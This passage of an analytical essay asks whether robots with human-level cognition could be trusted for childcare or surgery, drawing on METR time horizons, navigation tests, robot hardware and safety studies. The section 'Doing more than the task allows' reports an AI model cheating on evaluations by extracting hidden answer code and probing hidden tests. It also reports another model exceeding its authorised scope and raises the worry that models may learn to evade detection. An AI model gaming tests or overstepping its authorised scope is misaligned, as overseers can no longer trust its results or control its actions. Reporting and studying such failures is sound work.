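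Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a web page that took its values from METR's data file on 6 October 2026, lists both horizons for six models:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
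| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

Claude Opus 4.6 has twice the 50% horizon of GPT-5.2 but almost the same 80% horizon, so on these figures it can attempt much harder work without being much more dependable. The figures are very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon that runs from 27 to 170 minutes. The table leaves out newer models because METR had not published 80% horizons for them.

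The choice of curve adds to the uncertainty. When METR changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 80% horizon nearly doubled, but the 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to nine, because a few failures at easy tasks had been flattening the whole curve. The human times are also rough. METR (2026) had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. The 50% figure for Claude Mythos Preview is above that limit.

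This evidence gives some support to the second premise, since it suggests that reliability improves as models become more capable, although with a delay. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. It finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% success, and expects the same at higher levels. Metavert gives a doubling time of about 129 days for the 50% horizon. If both horizons keep that pace and the 50% horizon is four to ten times as long as the 80% horizon, models will reach 80% success on a given length of task about nine to 14 months after they reach 50%.

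An 80% success rate is still far too low for childcare, and METR's data can't support estimates at the rates that matter. The formula would put the 99% horizon at about 19 seconds for Claude Opus 4.6 and about three and a half minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, but neither estimate can be trusted. A lead researcher on the original time-horizon study, writing for METR (2026), says that horizons at 99% or more can't be estimated without much larger and better tests. Measuring them would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty, since a model that failed only the faulty tasks would look unreliable. The researcher adds that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because mistakes are costly and hard to detect.

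The horizons also do not measure how long a machine can keep working. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that rule, a day of childcare is mostly a long series of short tasks, such as cutting up an apple or finding a shoe. A robot would need to almost never fail at these one- or two-minute tasks, rather than have a 50% horizon of eight hours. METR's formula fits least well for tasks that short. The horizons are even shorter for physical work. For example, METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

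### Doing more than the task allows

A system may also reach its goal by doing something it was not supposed to do. METR (2026) observed this when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to get information about hidden tests. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent program.

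Because of the cheating, METR could not settle on a time horizon for the model. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave a 50% horizon of about 11 hours, leaving them out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measure of the model's capability. But for someone who wants to rely on the model, counting cheating as failure is the natural choice. A robot asked to keep a baby monitor quiet has failed if it does so by moving the baby out of the microphone's range.

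The wording of METR's tasks and prompts may have affected how often the model cheated, so it could cheat more or less often in ordinary use. METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. It would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence of reliability when the system may be able to detect a test. Ordinary equipment does not raise this problem, because it works the same way whether or not someone is inspecting it.

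OpenAI again had trouble keeping a model within limits in September 2026, when it shelved the planned October release of the newer GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). It was nevertheless capable enough to be a candidate for release. In surgery, the authorised scope includes what the patient agreed to. A surgeon who removes a healthy organ without permission has failed her patient, however skilfully she operates, and a robot with excellent technique could fail in the same way.

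### The way out of a fire

Software tests involve few decisions about people in danger. In *Before We Trust Them*, Han, Seo and colleagues (2026) designed six navigation tasks, some involving such decisions, and ran each language model 100 times on each version of each task. Two tasks used maps made of typed symbols, one fully visible and one with some squares unknown. Two used sequences of photographs taken along a route, and two used written descriptions.

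In one written task, the model had to choose between four directions during a fire. In the easy version, all five models tested on it chose the exit every time. The hard version added that important thesis documents were elsewhere in the building. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash still chose the exit in all 100 runs, and GPT-4o did so in 98. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is newer than Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose it in only 67. It sent people towards the documents in 32 runs and into a server room in one. Llama-3-8b, a small model, chose the exit in 46.

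The results on the maps were just as uneven. Gemini 2.0 Flash found a valid route through the easy map every time, but never through the normal or hard maps. GPT-5 solved all three every time, and succeeded in 93% of runs on a map where the only route to the goal crossed an unknown square. Assuming that such squares could not be crossed and reporting that no route existed also counted as a success. Some of its failures involved diagonal moves, which the instructions had forbidden. In another written task, GPT-5 correctly worked out which way a character was facing after a series of turns in 98% of runs on the easy version, 82% on the normal version and 100% on the hard one. Results like these make it unsafe to infer, as a parent naturally would, that a robot that has handled a hard situation can be trusted with an easier one.

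These models are no longer the best available, and newer ones may do better on the same tasks. The tasks are also artificial, since a model that reads about a fire does not see smoke or hear anyone shouting. Running one description 100 times measures how consistently a model answers it, but gives little evidence about other fires. Even for this description, GPT-5's perfect score is compatible with about one wrong direction in 28, because the 95% confidence interval goes down to 96.4%. Gemini 2.5 Flash was clearly able to find the exit, because it did so in two runs out of three and in every run of the easy version. It was unreliable because it sometimes put a thesis ahead of people's lives, which almost no adult would do. A childcare robot would face a milder form of the same conflict if it had been told to finish the laundry and a child began to choke.

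### What "human-level" would have to mean

A defender of the premise can reply that none of these systems has human-level cognition. A person or robot that sent people towards a pile of papers during a fire would not be thinking as well as a competent adult, so a human-level robot must by definition have closed these gaps.

Rabanser and colleagues answer a similar objection, that a capable enough model would also be reliable. They agree that a model would be perfectly consistent if it never made a mistake, but point out that present models are far from that. A robot with human-level cognition would still make mistakes, because competent adults do. Even if it made no more mistakes than they do, its mistakes could be more dangerous.

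The answer depends on what "human-level" means. The definition used so far leaves out how often the robot makes mistakes, so the claim that human-level cognition brings human-level reliability is empirical and could be false. Evidence from present systems does not refute the claim, because those systems are not human-level, but it is a reason not to take reliability for granted. Models have become much more capable in two years, while their consistency has hardly improved.

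A more demanding definition would require the robot's AI to be able to replace people in every job they can do remotely, which makes the premise considerably more plausible. Mistakes in some of those jobs, such as directing air traffic, can kill, and no sensible employer would give such a job to a system that worked only half the time. An AI that had done all of them well for years would have shown a great deal of reliability. But it would have shown this under the conditions of those jobs, often with colleagues to correct it, and in many remote jobs someone can review the work before it takes effect. Its record would be a good reason to try it in a nursery under supervision.

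The defender could go further and call a robot human-level only if its judgement and attention fail no more often than a competent adult's. The premise is then true by definition, but it no longer gives anyone a reason to trust a particular robot. Before parents and hospitals could accept that a robot was human-level in this sense, its makers would have to measure how often it failed at looking after children or operating on patients. The label would then add nothing to what parents and hospitals already knew from the measurement about the robot's reliability.

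## Hands, wear, falls and safe stopping

Even a robot whose judgement and attention never failed would have to carry out its decisions with motors, gears and sensors. The third premise of the argument from human equivalence is that this body would be as reliable as a human one. A robot's body is better in some ways, since its arm need not tremble or tire and it cannot faint. But a human hand feels far more than a robot's, human skin and bone repair themselves, and a person doesn't need a battery to stay standing.

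### What a hand feels

Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, argued in 2025 that the humanoid makers Tesla and Figure were training their robots on the wrong data. He describes two films from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, who studies touch at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips anaesthetised, she fails several times to pick up a match, fumbles with the one she finally gets, and takes about four times as long. She had the same mind and muscles in both films, though she might have improved with practice.

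The hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some respond to gentle indentation and others to stretching. One kind, the Meissner corpuscle, detects the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip, which helps a person tighten her grip in time. Sensors in the muscles and tendons register how hard she is pulling. Anyone holding a wet, wriggling baby in a bath relies on all of these.

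A film of someone bathing a child shows where the hands go, but not how hard they press. To train robots, Tesla had workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they folded shirts and picked things up, and Figure planned to use first-person video of people. Other developers record a person operating the robot remotely, but the operator feels little or nothing of what the robot touches. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who guessed from videos that robots trained on such recordings are accurate to within one to three centimetres, which is good enough for folding towels. A bile duct is a few millimetres wide, so surgery needs purpose-built machines that are far more precise.

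Brooks argues that the success of learning systems with huge amounts of speech, images and text does not show that they will master touch too, because in each case engineers first put the data into a form that suited the task. Speech recognition, for example, splits sound into short frames and frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers developed to preserve what a listener needs to understand the speaker. Nobody has an equivalent way to record, store and replay touch. Brooks also thinks developers are trying to teach robots the wrong thing. They usually train a policy, a program that goes straight from the current sensor readings to the next action, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

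Brooks makes a stronger case against relying on video alone than against robots ever becoming dexterous. One of his readers pointed out that Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch, manages everyday life and has a job. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that without touch nobody can reach into a bag and find the right object without looking. Another reader suggested using other signals, such as infrared or ultrasound. Brooks accepted that but rejected the idea that ordinary cameras would be enough. Some researchers already collect richer data. In a system from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, a person wears a glove with a robot hand attached and moves the robot's fingers by moving her own. She feels some of the force at the joints, while touch sensors on the robot hand record the contact.

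Tesla evidently wants touch sensors as well, whatever it uses for training. In the autumn 2026 interview that Teslarati reported, Musk talked about how hard the sensors are to make. He also said that one of the hardest things was "to do precision and force at the same time", as in driving a small self-tapping screw into wood, and that nobody had yet demonstrated it. Brooks thought in 2025 that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. His company sells wheeled warehouse robots and has had to explain to investors why they are not humanoids, so he has a commercial reason to be pessimistic, while Musk has one to be optimistic. Both men find robot hands very difficult, and that is better evidence than either one's forecast.

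A robot with no sense of touch in its hands could not feel how firmly it was holding a baby, even if its cognition were perfect and it knew how firm its grip should be. It could partly compensate by watching closely and moving slowly. Moving slowly is harmless when folding a towel, but a slow robot may not catch a child who is rolling off a changing table.

### Joints and sensors wear out

Mean time between failures is the average running time from one failure to the next. If a part fails at a constant rate λ per hour, its mean time between failures is 1/λ hours. Parts are in series if the failure of any one stops the whole system. Their failure rates add, so n identical parts in series fail at a rate of nλ, and the mean time between failures falls to 1/(nλ).

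A humanoid with two five-fingered hands can easily have 40 joints. If each joint runs for an average of 20,000 hours between failures, which is more than two years without a break, and the robot fails whenever any joint does, the robot averages 500 hours between failures, or about 12 weeks of full-time childcare. It has a 98.4% chance of getting through an eight-hour day without a joint failing, but less than a 2% chance of getting through a 2,000-hour year. For the robot to average 10,000 hours, each joint would have to average 400,000, or about 46 years of continuous running.

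These numbers are only illustrative, and treating every joint as essential is too pessimistic, because a robot can often manage without one finger. A robot with good judgement could also notice a motor running hot and refuse to pick up the baby until someone had replaced the motor. Still, faults would be far more common than deaths in childcare. On Wrigley and Dreby's figures, about one child dies for every 97 million hours spent with a sitter. A robot with a fault every 500 hours could match this rate only if no more than about one fault in 194,000 killed a child, even if nothing else ever went wrong. The robot's response to a fault therefore matters at least as much as how often it has one.

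A part can wear out long before its mean time between failures. If one in a thousand thirty-year-olds dies each year, their mean time between failures is a thousand years, but none of them will live that long. The figure describes parts that fail at random in the middle of their lives. Once parts start to wear out, the failure rate climbs and the figure no longer applies.

Wear is a serious problem for robot hands, which do not regrow worn skin as a carer's fingertips do. Musk said in the same interview that it was hard to make touch sensors that deform elastically and do not break "after a few thousand cycles". If a robot gripped something once a minute, a sensor that lasted 3,000 cycles would wear out in just over six eight-hour days.

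La Opinión's *Tesla fabrica Optimus en California, pero ¿para qué servirá?* reports that when Tesla presented its results for the third quarter of 2026, Musk said the company still had to adjust the design of Optimus because the robot had to be safe, reliable and durable, and could not wear out in a month. He was stating a requirement and gave no figure for how long the robots last, but a chief executive has little reason to mention wear to investors unless it is a real concern.

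Owners can deal with wear by replacing parts before they are likely to fail, as airlines do. A hospital has technicians who can inspect a surgical robot between operations and throw away an instrument after a fixed number of uses. A family would have to send a childcare robot in for servicing, and would be tempted to put it off.

### Kicks and falls in public

People have springy legs that store energy in the tendons and release it at the next step. According to Brooks, today's humanoids have stiff legs and use powerful motors to correct any loss of balance. If a correction fails and the robot falls, its solid metal legs can swing freely with the energy from those motors and hit anyone nearby.

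Small humanoids can give a false impression of how dangerous a full-sized one is. A robot that is twice as large in every direction has 2³, or eight, times the mass, and Brooks concludes that it needs at least eight times the energy. Its fall releases 2⁴, or 16, times the energy, because eight times the mass drops from twice the height. He advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-sized walking robot. But a carer has to work within arm's reach of a child, and a child can run up to a robot that is keeping its distance.

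A reply below Brooks's essay, apparently from someone at Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, defended keeping such robots physically separate from workers for now. The writer called 24 months a conservative estimate for a robot that could safely leave its enclosure. Brooks, who was once standing too close to a Digit when it fell, remained sceptical. Even if the estimate was right, it was for industrial sites, where everyone nearby is an adult.

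Humanoids have already hurt children at public shows. On 1 June 2026, a robot performing martial arts at an amusement park in Urumqi, in China's Xinjiang region, kicked a boy in the abdomen. He bent over in pain but had no serious injuries, according to TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show, and HK's LegCo discussion* (2026). The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, lists the robot as probably a G1, a small humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree, and the cause of the kick as unknown. The boy's parent said the park's manager was controlling the robot, the Hong Kong journalist 林 reported in *有片｜新疆男童遭機械人踢中捂腹蹲地 網民：家長及景區皆有責任*.

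A five-year-old girl was hurt more seriously at a science museum in Xiangyang in November 2025, when a Unitree robot kicked her in the face. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches. City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her* reports that a staff member was operating the robot by remote control, and that the museum blamed the operator for misjudging the safe distance. If the boy's parent was also right, people were controlling both robots, so the kicks are poor evidence of how a robot with human-level cognition would behave. They do show that a humanoid can injure a child without any mechanical fault.

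In other cases the robot itself seems to have malfunctioned. The Chinese news magazine 中国新闻周刊, in *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), describes a humanoid about 1.6 metres tall that suddenly left its planned path at a show in Chengdu in February 2026 and knocked over an elderly spectator, who was bruised. In October, Unitree's new H2-X lost part of a leg after a failed side flip, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026). Childcare doesn't require side flips, but a robot that breaks in an ordinary fall could leave a child unattended. News outlets rarely cover shows that go well, so these cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

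At the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026, a humanoid toppled onto its back and thrashed its arms and legs after its remote-control link reportedly failed. NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference, Operators Struggle to Stop* describes engineers struggling to restrain it and turn it off, and mentions no injuries. In Mint, the columnist Mala Bhargava responded by calling for home robots to have a hardware switch that cuts the power to their movements. Such a switch would have worked well in Beijing because the robot was already on the floor, but it would have made a standing robot fall.

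### A robot that cannot just switch off

A safe state is a condition that a machine can enter when something goes wrong and in which it harms no one. An industrial arm on a fixed base can usually reach one easily by cutting its power, after which it stops and stays still without electricity or a computer. A walking robot has to keep balancing to stand still, so it is safe only while its motors, sensors and software keep working. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, call this difference the fail-passive gap.

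Ding and colleagues work at Siemens, which makes industrial safety equipment. They had a Unitree G1 robot carry a one-inch cube between two stations beside a conveyor, in a space of 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone crossing it, guarded the open side. If a person crossed the beams or pressed an emergency button, a safety controller sent the robot a wireless command to stop and stay balanced.

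For comparison, Ding and colleagues took a Siemens example of an emergency stop for ordinary machinery, which ends with two heavy-duty switches cutting the power. Its probability of dangerous failure is about 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one in 136 million hours. Engineers can calculate this from data on the individual parts, including the mean time to dangerous failure, which counts only failures that could stop the safeguard from working. Ding and colleagues could not give such a figure for the humanoid, because the last step of its stop depends on Unitree's own balancing software, which has no established failure rate and runs on a computer without a safety rating.

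The robot took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop. Detecting a person and sending the stop command brought the worst case to about 1.1 seconds. Safety engineers assume that people walk at 1.6 metres per second, so someone could get almost 1.8 metres past the light curtain before the robot stopped. A factory can place the curtain further from the robot, but that wouldn't protect a child the robot is already holding.

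Ding and colleagues also cut the robot's communications in four ways, three times each. In all 12 trials it came to a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, especially after what happened in Beijing, but 12 trials are very few. A robot that fell in one stop out of ten would still have a 28% chance of staying upright in all 12.

Stopping can itself cause a fall. A robot with one foot in the air usually has to finish its step before it can stand still, and braking too hard can throw it off balance. Some researchers have trained a monitor to predict when a humanoid is about to lose the ability to stop safely, so that it can intervene in time. Ding and colleagues think this could reduce the risk, but the monitor's predictions are only probabilities. Walking robots also still lack a dedicated safety standard. Even a robot with perfect judgment about when to stop could not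 stay upright without power.

### An artery and a staircase

Suppose a surgical robot is holding a torn artery closed when it detects a fault in its own arm. If it cuts the power and its jaws open, the bleeding starts again. If the jaws lock and the arm goes rigid, the bleeding stays under control, but the artery may tear when the patient's body moves, and the arm may be in the surgeon's way. It would be better for a spring to keep the jaws closed while the arm supports its own weight and lets the staff move it. Someone could then clamp the artery and release the jaws by hand. But if the robot has just gripped the main bile duct by mistake, it should let go. The safe state depends on what the instrument is holding, so the robot has to know this before the fault occurs.

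Suppose a robot is carrying an infant downstairs when a motor in its knee fails. If the robot cuts the power, it will fall with the baby and may land on her. It can't freeze mid-step or leave the baby on a stair. It might manage to stand with both feet on one stair, but it would then have to balance on a bad knee until someone came, and the parents may be out for hours. The nearest good safe state is at the bottom of the stairs with the baby in her cot, perhaps a minute away, so the robot has to keep walking until then with a broken motor.

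A fail-operational system is designed to keep working after a fault because stopping would be dangerous. For example, an airliner can fly on after losing an engine. A robot that carried babies would need a spare for everything that keeps it upright, including motors, power supplies and computers. If two computers disagree, one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't reveal which, so designers often use three and let the majority decide.

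Spares can help a great deal if they fail independently. If either of two motors can work the knee and each fails once in 20,000 hours, the chance that the second will fail within a minute of the first is about one in 1.2 million. The robot would lose both within a minute of each other about once in 12 billion hours. But a single event, such as a spilled bath or an overheated leg, could disable both motors, which is called a common-cause failure. Ding and colleagues mention 10% as a cautious estimate of the share of failures with a common cause in the Siemens emergency stop. With the same share, the knee would lose both motors about once in 200,000 hours. The second motor would then make the knee ten times as reliable as it would be with one motor, compared with 600,000 times if the failures were independent.

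Backup parts make breakdowns more frequent, because there is more to break, though each breakdown is less likely to hurt anyone. They also add weight, which makes any fall worse. And they protect a child only if the family stops using the robot to carry her after the first motor fails, which parents in a hurry may not do.

Surgery is the easier case. A surgical robot can stand on a fixed base, and if it can hold still safely for a minute or two, people in the room can take over. The third premise could well be true of such a machine for a limited set of operations. It is much less plausible for a humanoid alone in a house with a baby, and greater intelligence would not change this unless the robot also had better hands, longer-lasting parts and a way to keep walking after a fault.

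A manufacturer could avoid some of these problems by replacing legs with wheels, which Brooks expects to happen in humanoids before long. A wheeled robot with a wide, heavy base would stay upright when its power failed. It could look after a baby on one floor but could not carry her downstairs in a fire.

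## Robots in the home and the demands of childcare

To clear a table or run a bath, a robot needs good balance, a sense of touch, and a policy that turns what it senses, and often a spoken instruction, into movements.

### From a camera image to a movement

When a parent asks a robot to put a cup in the sink, the robot's policy receives the instruction, the latest camera images and the positions of the robot's joints. It then produces a short series of movements, which Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, calls an action chunk. A chunk might, for example, specify where the hand should be at each of the next 16 time steps. The robot might carry out the first eight steps, then take new images and compute another 16.

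Human operators guide a robot through a task many times, and training adjusts a neural network until it produces similar movements in similar situations. The most capable policies, known as vision-language-action models, start from a network already trained on text and images from the internet, so the network may recognise a cup before it has controlled an arm.

A robot can fail when a situation is too different from its training. Low evening sun, a cup without a handle or the words "pop that by the taps" may be new to the network, but it will still produce a movement. Agia lists lighting, surroundings, wording, and an object's shape, position and appearance among the changes that disrupt today's models. A network can also learn the wrong cue. If a red towel always hung beside the sink during training, the robot may reach towards the towel even when it hangs somewhere else. Designers may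 be unable to foresee such failures.

Small errors also compound. If the hand ends up two centimetres too far left, the next image shows a scene that skilled operators rarely produced, so the next movement is likely to be worse. Other errors stay hidden for a while. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes robots that look competent at every step while risk builds up, as when a robot sets a cup too near the edge of a table and knocks it off ten minutes later.

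Agia built a monitor to catch failures while they are happening. There are often several good ways to do a task, such as reaching round a vase on the left or on the right. A policy that picks at random can choose left in one chunk and right in the next, and hit the vase. If each chunk covers h steps and the robot replans after k, consecutive chunks overlap by h − k steps, or eight in the example above. The monitor measures how much the policy's plans for those steps have changed. A separate vision-language model checks video of the robot for cases where its plans stay consistent but it has stopped making progress.

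Together they detected over 97% of failures in tasks such as closing a box and tucking in a chair. But Agia counted a failure as detected if the warning came at any point in the attempt, and a late warning is little use when a robot is carrying a baby.

### Where the 12% comes from

Robots succeed at 12% of "real household tasks", such as folding clothes and washing dishes, according to *Technical Performance* and *Inside the AI Index* (2026). Both are summaries by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) of its yearly survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The survey is also the source of the failure rate in the title of Ticong's (2026) April article for the technology site eWeek, *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*.

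The tasks came from BEHAVIOR-1K, which the full report describes as a simulation benchmark of 1,000 activities, chosen by asking people what they wanted robots to do at home. The 12% is the winning score in a 2025 competition that used 50 of these activities, with ten held-out versions of each. BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* (2025) shows that the winners, an independent team called Robot Learning Collective, fully completed 12.4% of tasks on the held-out test, which would be 62 successes in 500 attempts. With partial credit, they scored 26%. Nvidia's team came second with 11.4%, although it had beaten the winners by 14.4% to 11.2% on the public version of the test.

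Robot Learning Collective's *Winning BEHAVIOR 1K Challenge* gives some reasons the tasks were hard. The training data contained only successful demonstrations, so the policy had no examples of recovering from a mistake. Many moments also looked alike, so a robot in front of a closed fridge can't tell from the image alone whether it has already put the milk away.

A simulated score can understate or overstate what robots can do. Companies with far more data may have better robots than a team competing for a small prize. But high scores, such as the 89.4% that Stanford HAI reports for short tasks on RLBench, another simulated benchmark, also deserve suspicion. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) audited five other benchmarks. On one of them, a tiny model that could not read the instructions scored at or near the best reported result,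 so a robot could apparently do very well on that test while ignoring what people tell it.

The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) doubled its number of tasks to 100 for its second year and planned to announce the winners on 4 November. Its updates page lists no second-year scores, and the 12.4% figure is already a year old.

### What home robots do unaided

Evidence from real machines is more encouraging for some chores. In February 2026 Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, reviewed what robots could do without human control for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. They covered six household tasks:

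| Task | What robots had done | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Folding laundry | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans | Commercial use beyond simple items such as towels |
| Tidying a bedroom | Put things away and made beds in unfamiliar homes | Reliable success at the first try |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Loaded a dishwasher, wiped surfaces | One robot that could do the whole job |
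| Taking out the rubbish | Dropped a bag into an outdoor bin | Taking the bag out of an indoor bin and closing it |
| Watering plants | Picked up a can and poured | Avoiding the leaves and the floor |
| Cooking | Made an omelette and a peanut butter sandwich | Pasta, salad and learning new recipes |

The most reliable result came from DYNA Robotics, whose robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4% success and no human help. That is about five failures in a day with one of the easiest household objects to handle, in a task where failure does no harm.

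1X, Figure and Tesla make humanoid robots that they hope to put in homes. 1X opened a waiting list for its NEO, at about $20,000 or $499 a month, and planned American deliveries for 2026. NEO has watered plants on film, but Rivière and Denain thought a person was probably controlling it. Figure's robots gave the most complete demonstration of loading a dishwasher, though without cutlery, and tidied around a sofa in what looked like a controlled setting. Tesla's Optimus put a rubbish bag in a bin in a training warehouse. None of the 14 household, industrial and navigation tasks in their review involved looking after a child.

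When a robot can't cope, a company can have a person control it remotely, which is called teleoperation. Loki Robotics, which runs cleaning robots in offices and on campuses, told Rivière and Denain's readers that many unusual cases needed a remote operator. This works well for cleaning because a robot that is stuck outside a lift can wait. In childcare the unusual case may be a child who can't breathe, so the operator would have to take over within seconds. An operator who must be ready to do that all evening is in effect babysitting by video link, with robot hands that are worse than human ones.

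### Dangers that depend on meaning

Robot engineers have traditionally defined safety in physical terms. They identify dangerous states, such as an arm touching a person with too much force, and design the robot to avoid them. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is too narrow for a robot that does many jobs in a home. The paper gives the example of a robot handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old. The movement is gentle and nothing collides, but the child could choke. The same movement would be safe if the robot were handing the blueberry to her mother.

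A semantic hazard is a danger that comes from what an action means in context, not from force or collision. A robot told to clean the kitchen could create one by mixing bleach with ammonia. Engineers can't list every such hazard in advance, and the harm may come long after the action, as when a robot leaves a blanket on a switched-off heater that someone later turns on. Sinha and colleagues see no sharp line between semantic and physical dangers. A blueberry, for example, is a semantic hazard that becomes a physical one if it blocks an airway.

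Sinha and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose robots into three groups. The first is contextual hazards, which include physical and semantic dangers. The second is misalignment, in which a robot acts against people's values even though the user meant no harm. The robot may make a bad plan, carry out a good plan badly, or act inconsistently with its stated reasoning. Misalignment also includes frightening people, making rude gestures and deceiving, though they note that some deception is harmless, such as hiding a phone from a toddler. The third is people misusing a robot or attacking its software.

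These distinctions help explain why a robot that knows about a danger may still fail to prevent it. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simulated robot arm on 23 tasks, including watering a plant near a power strip, lighting a candle near flour and cutting fruit close to someone's hand. A language model that could also process images chose from ready-made skills such as grasping and pouring, and could ask a simulated person for help.

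Stanford HAI reported that GPT-4o had the best result, completing 64% of tasks safely. That score covers only the ten tasks that contained a hazard but could still be done safely, and it averages three categories: 63% on electrical hazards, 43% on fire and chemicals, and 88% on dangers to people. When Zhang and colleagues removed the option of asking for help, the score on dangers to people fell to zero, which alone would lower the average to about 35%. The models also received feedback from a checker that knew whether the scene was safe, and no home has such a checker. However, GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models would probably do better.

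The detailed results are more relevant to childcare than the headline score. In the fruit-cutting task, the smaller GPT-4o mini identified the danger to a person in all 100 runs but never asked for help, and every run ended unsafely. GPT-4o also identified the danger every time, but it asked for help in 88 runs and finished 80 of them safely. In the watering task, which involved pouring water next to a live power strip, giving GPT-4o mini a can that was easier to grasp raised its success rate from 64% to 100%, but its rate of safe success fell from 36% to zero.

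Telling the models to be careful had mixed effects. On four of the tasks, explicit safety instructions made GPT-4o's runs end safely more often, but the share in which it also completed the task fell by 38 percentage points. More than half of its runs now ended safely with the task unfinished, which is reasonable for a task involving a candle but would leave a baby unfed.

### Most of the job is watching

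A robot that never moves scores well on many safety tests, but in childcare doing nothing can be the worst failure. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, has a separate category, "vacuous-safe", for runs that count as safe only because the robot never touched anything relevant.

For much of an afternoon, a sitter does little that would look like work on camera. She half-listens from the kitchen, notices that a door has opened, and looks up when the noise from the next room stops. Many of the worst failures in childcare are omissions, such as not seeing that a child is choking or not wondering why he has gone quiet. The carer in Michigan was making lunch when the child she was looking after drowned in a pond, and she may have failed only at keeping watch.

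A robot would have an advantage in supervising children because it could watch several rooms at once through cameras and listen for a splash while chopping carrots. But parents could get much of that benefit by giving the cameras and an alarm to a human sitter, who would also have the dexterity of human hands.

A robot looking after a child must also decide when to raise an alarm. Suppose it judges every ten seconds whether the child is in trouble. In 2,000 hours of care a year, it makes 720,000 judgements. If only one in 10,000 of these is a false alarm and there is one real emergency that year, 72 of its 73 alarms would be false, and parents who received them all would soon stop hurrying home. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more emergencies. The natural solution is to go and look, as sitters do. This does little harm unless another child needs the carer at the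 same moment.

### A baby and a toddler at half past four

A robot is looking after a seven-month-old girl and her two-year-old brother for an hour. For the first half-hour it builds towers, wipes a nose and takes a shoe out of the toilet. Then it changes the baby, who screams because she hates being changed. Her brother has been chattering on the bedroom floor behind the robot. He finds a grape under the bed, puts it in his mouth and goes quiet.

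If a boy chokes while a robot is looking after him and a baby, the robot must notice that he has gone silent despite a much louder noise. It has to turn and see that his mouth is open, that he is not coughing and that his face is changing colour, and it has to know that a child with a fully blocked airway can't cry out. It must also keep track of the baby, who could not roll over last week but might today, and find a clear patch of floor.

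The robot then has to rank what it has perceived. The baby is making all the noise but is only cross, while her silent brother could die within minutes. If the robot goes straight to him, though, she may fall off the changing table. It should take two seconds to put the baby on the floor, then go to the boy. Rules such as "attend to the most urgent child first" and "never leave a task unfinished" would both lead to the wrong action.

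If the boy can cough, the robot should encourage him to keep coughing and watch him. If he can't, it should hit him firmly between the shoulder blades up to five times, then give abdominal thrusts if that fails, and call an ambulance while treating him. If his baby sister were choking, it would push on her chest instead of her abdomen, as first-aiders do. Throughout, it has to keep the baby away from whatever else is under the bed. Afterwards it should tell the parents, and a doctor should examine the boy if he needed thrusts.

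More often, the boy would have gone quiet because he was drawing on the wall. The robot would still have been right to check on him, even though doing so would have made the baby angrier.

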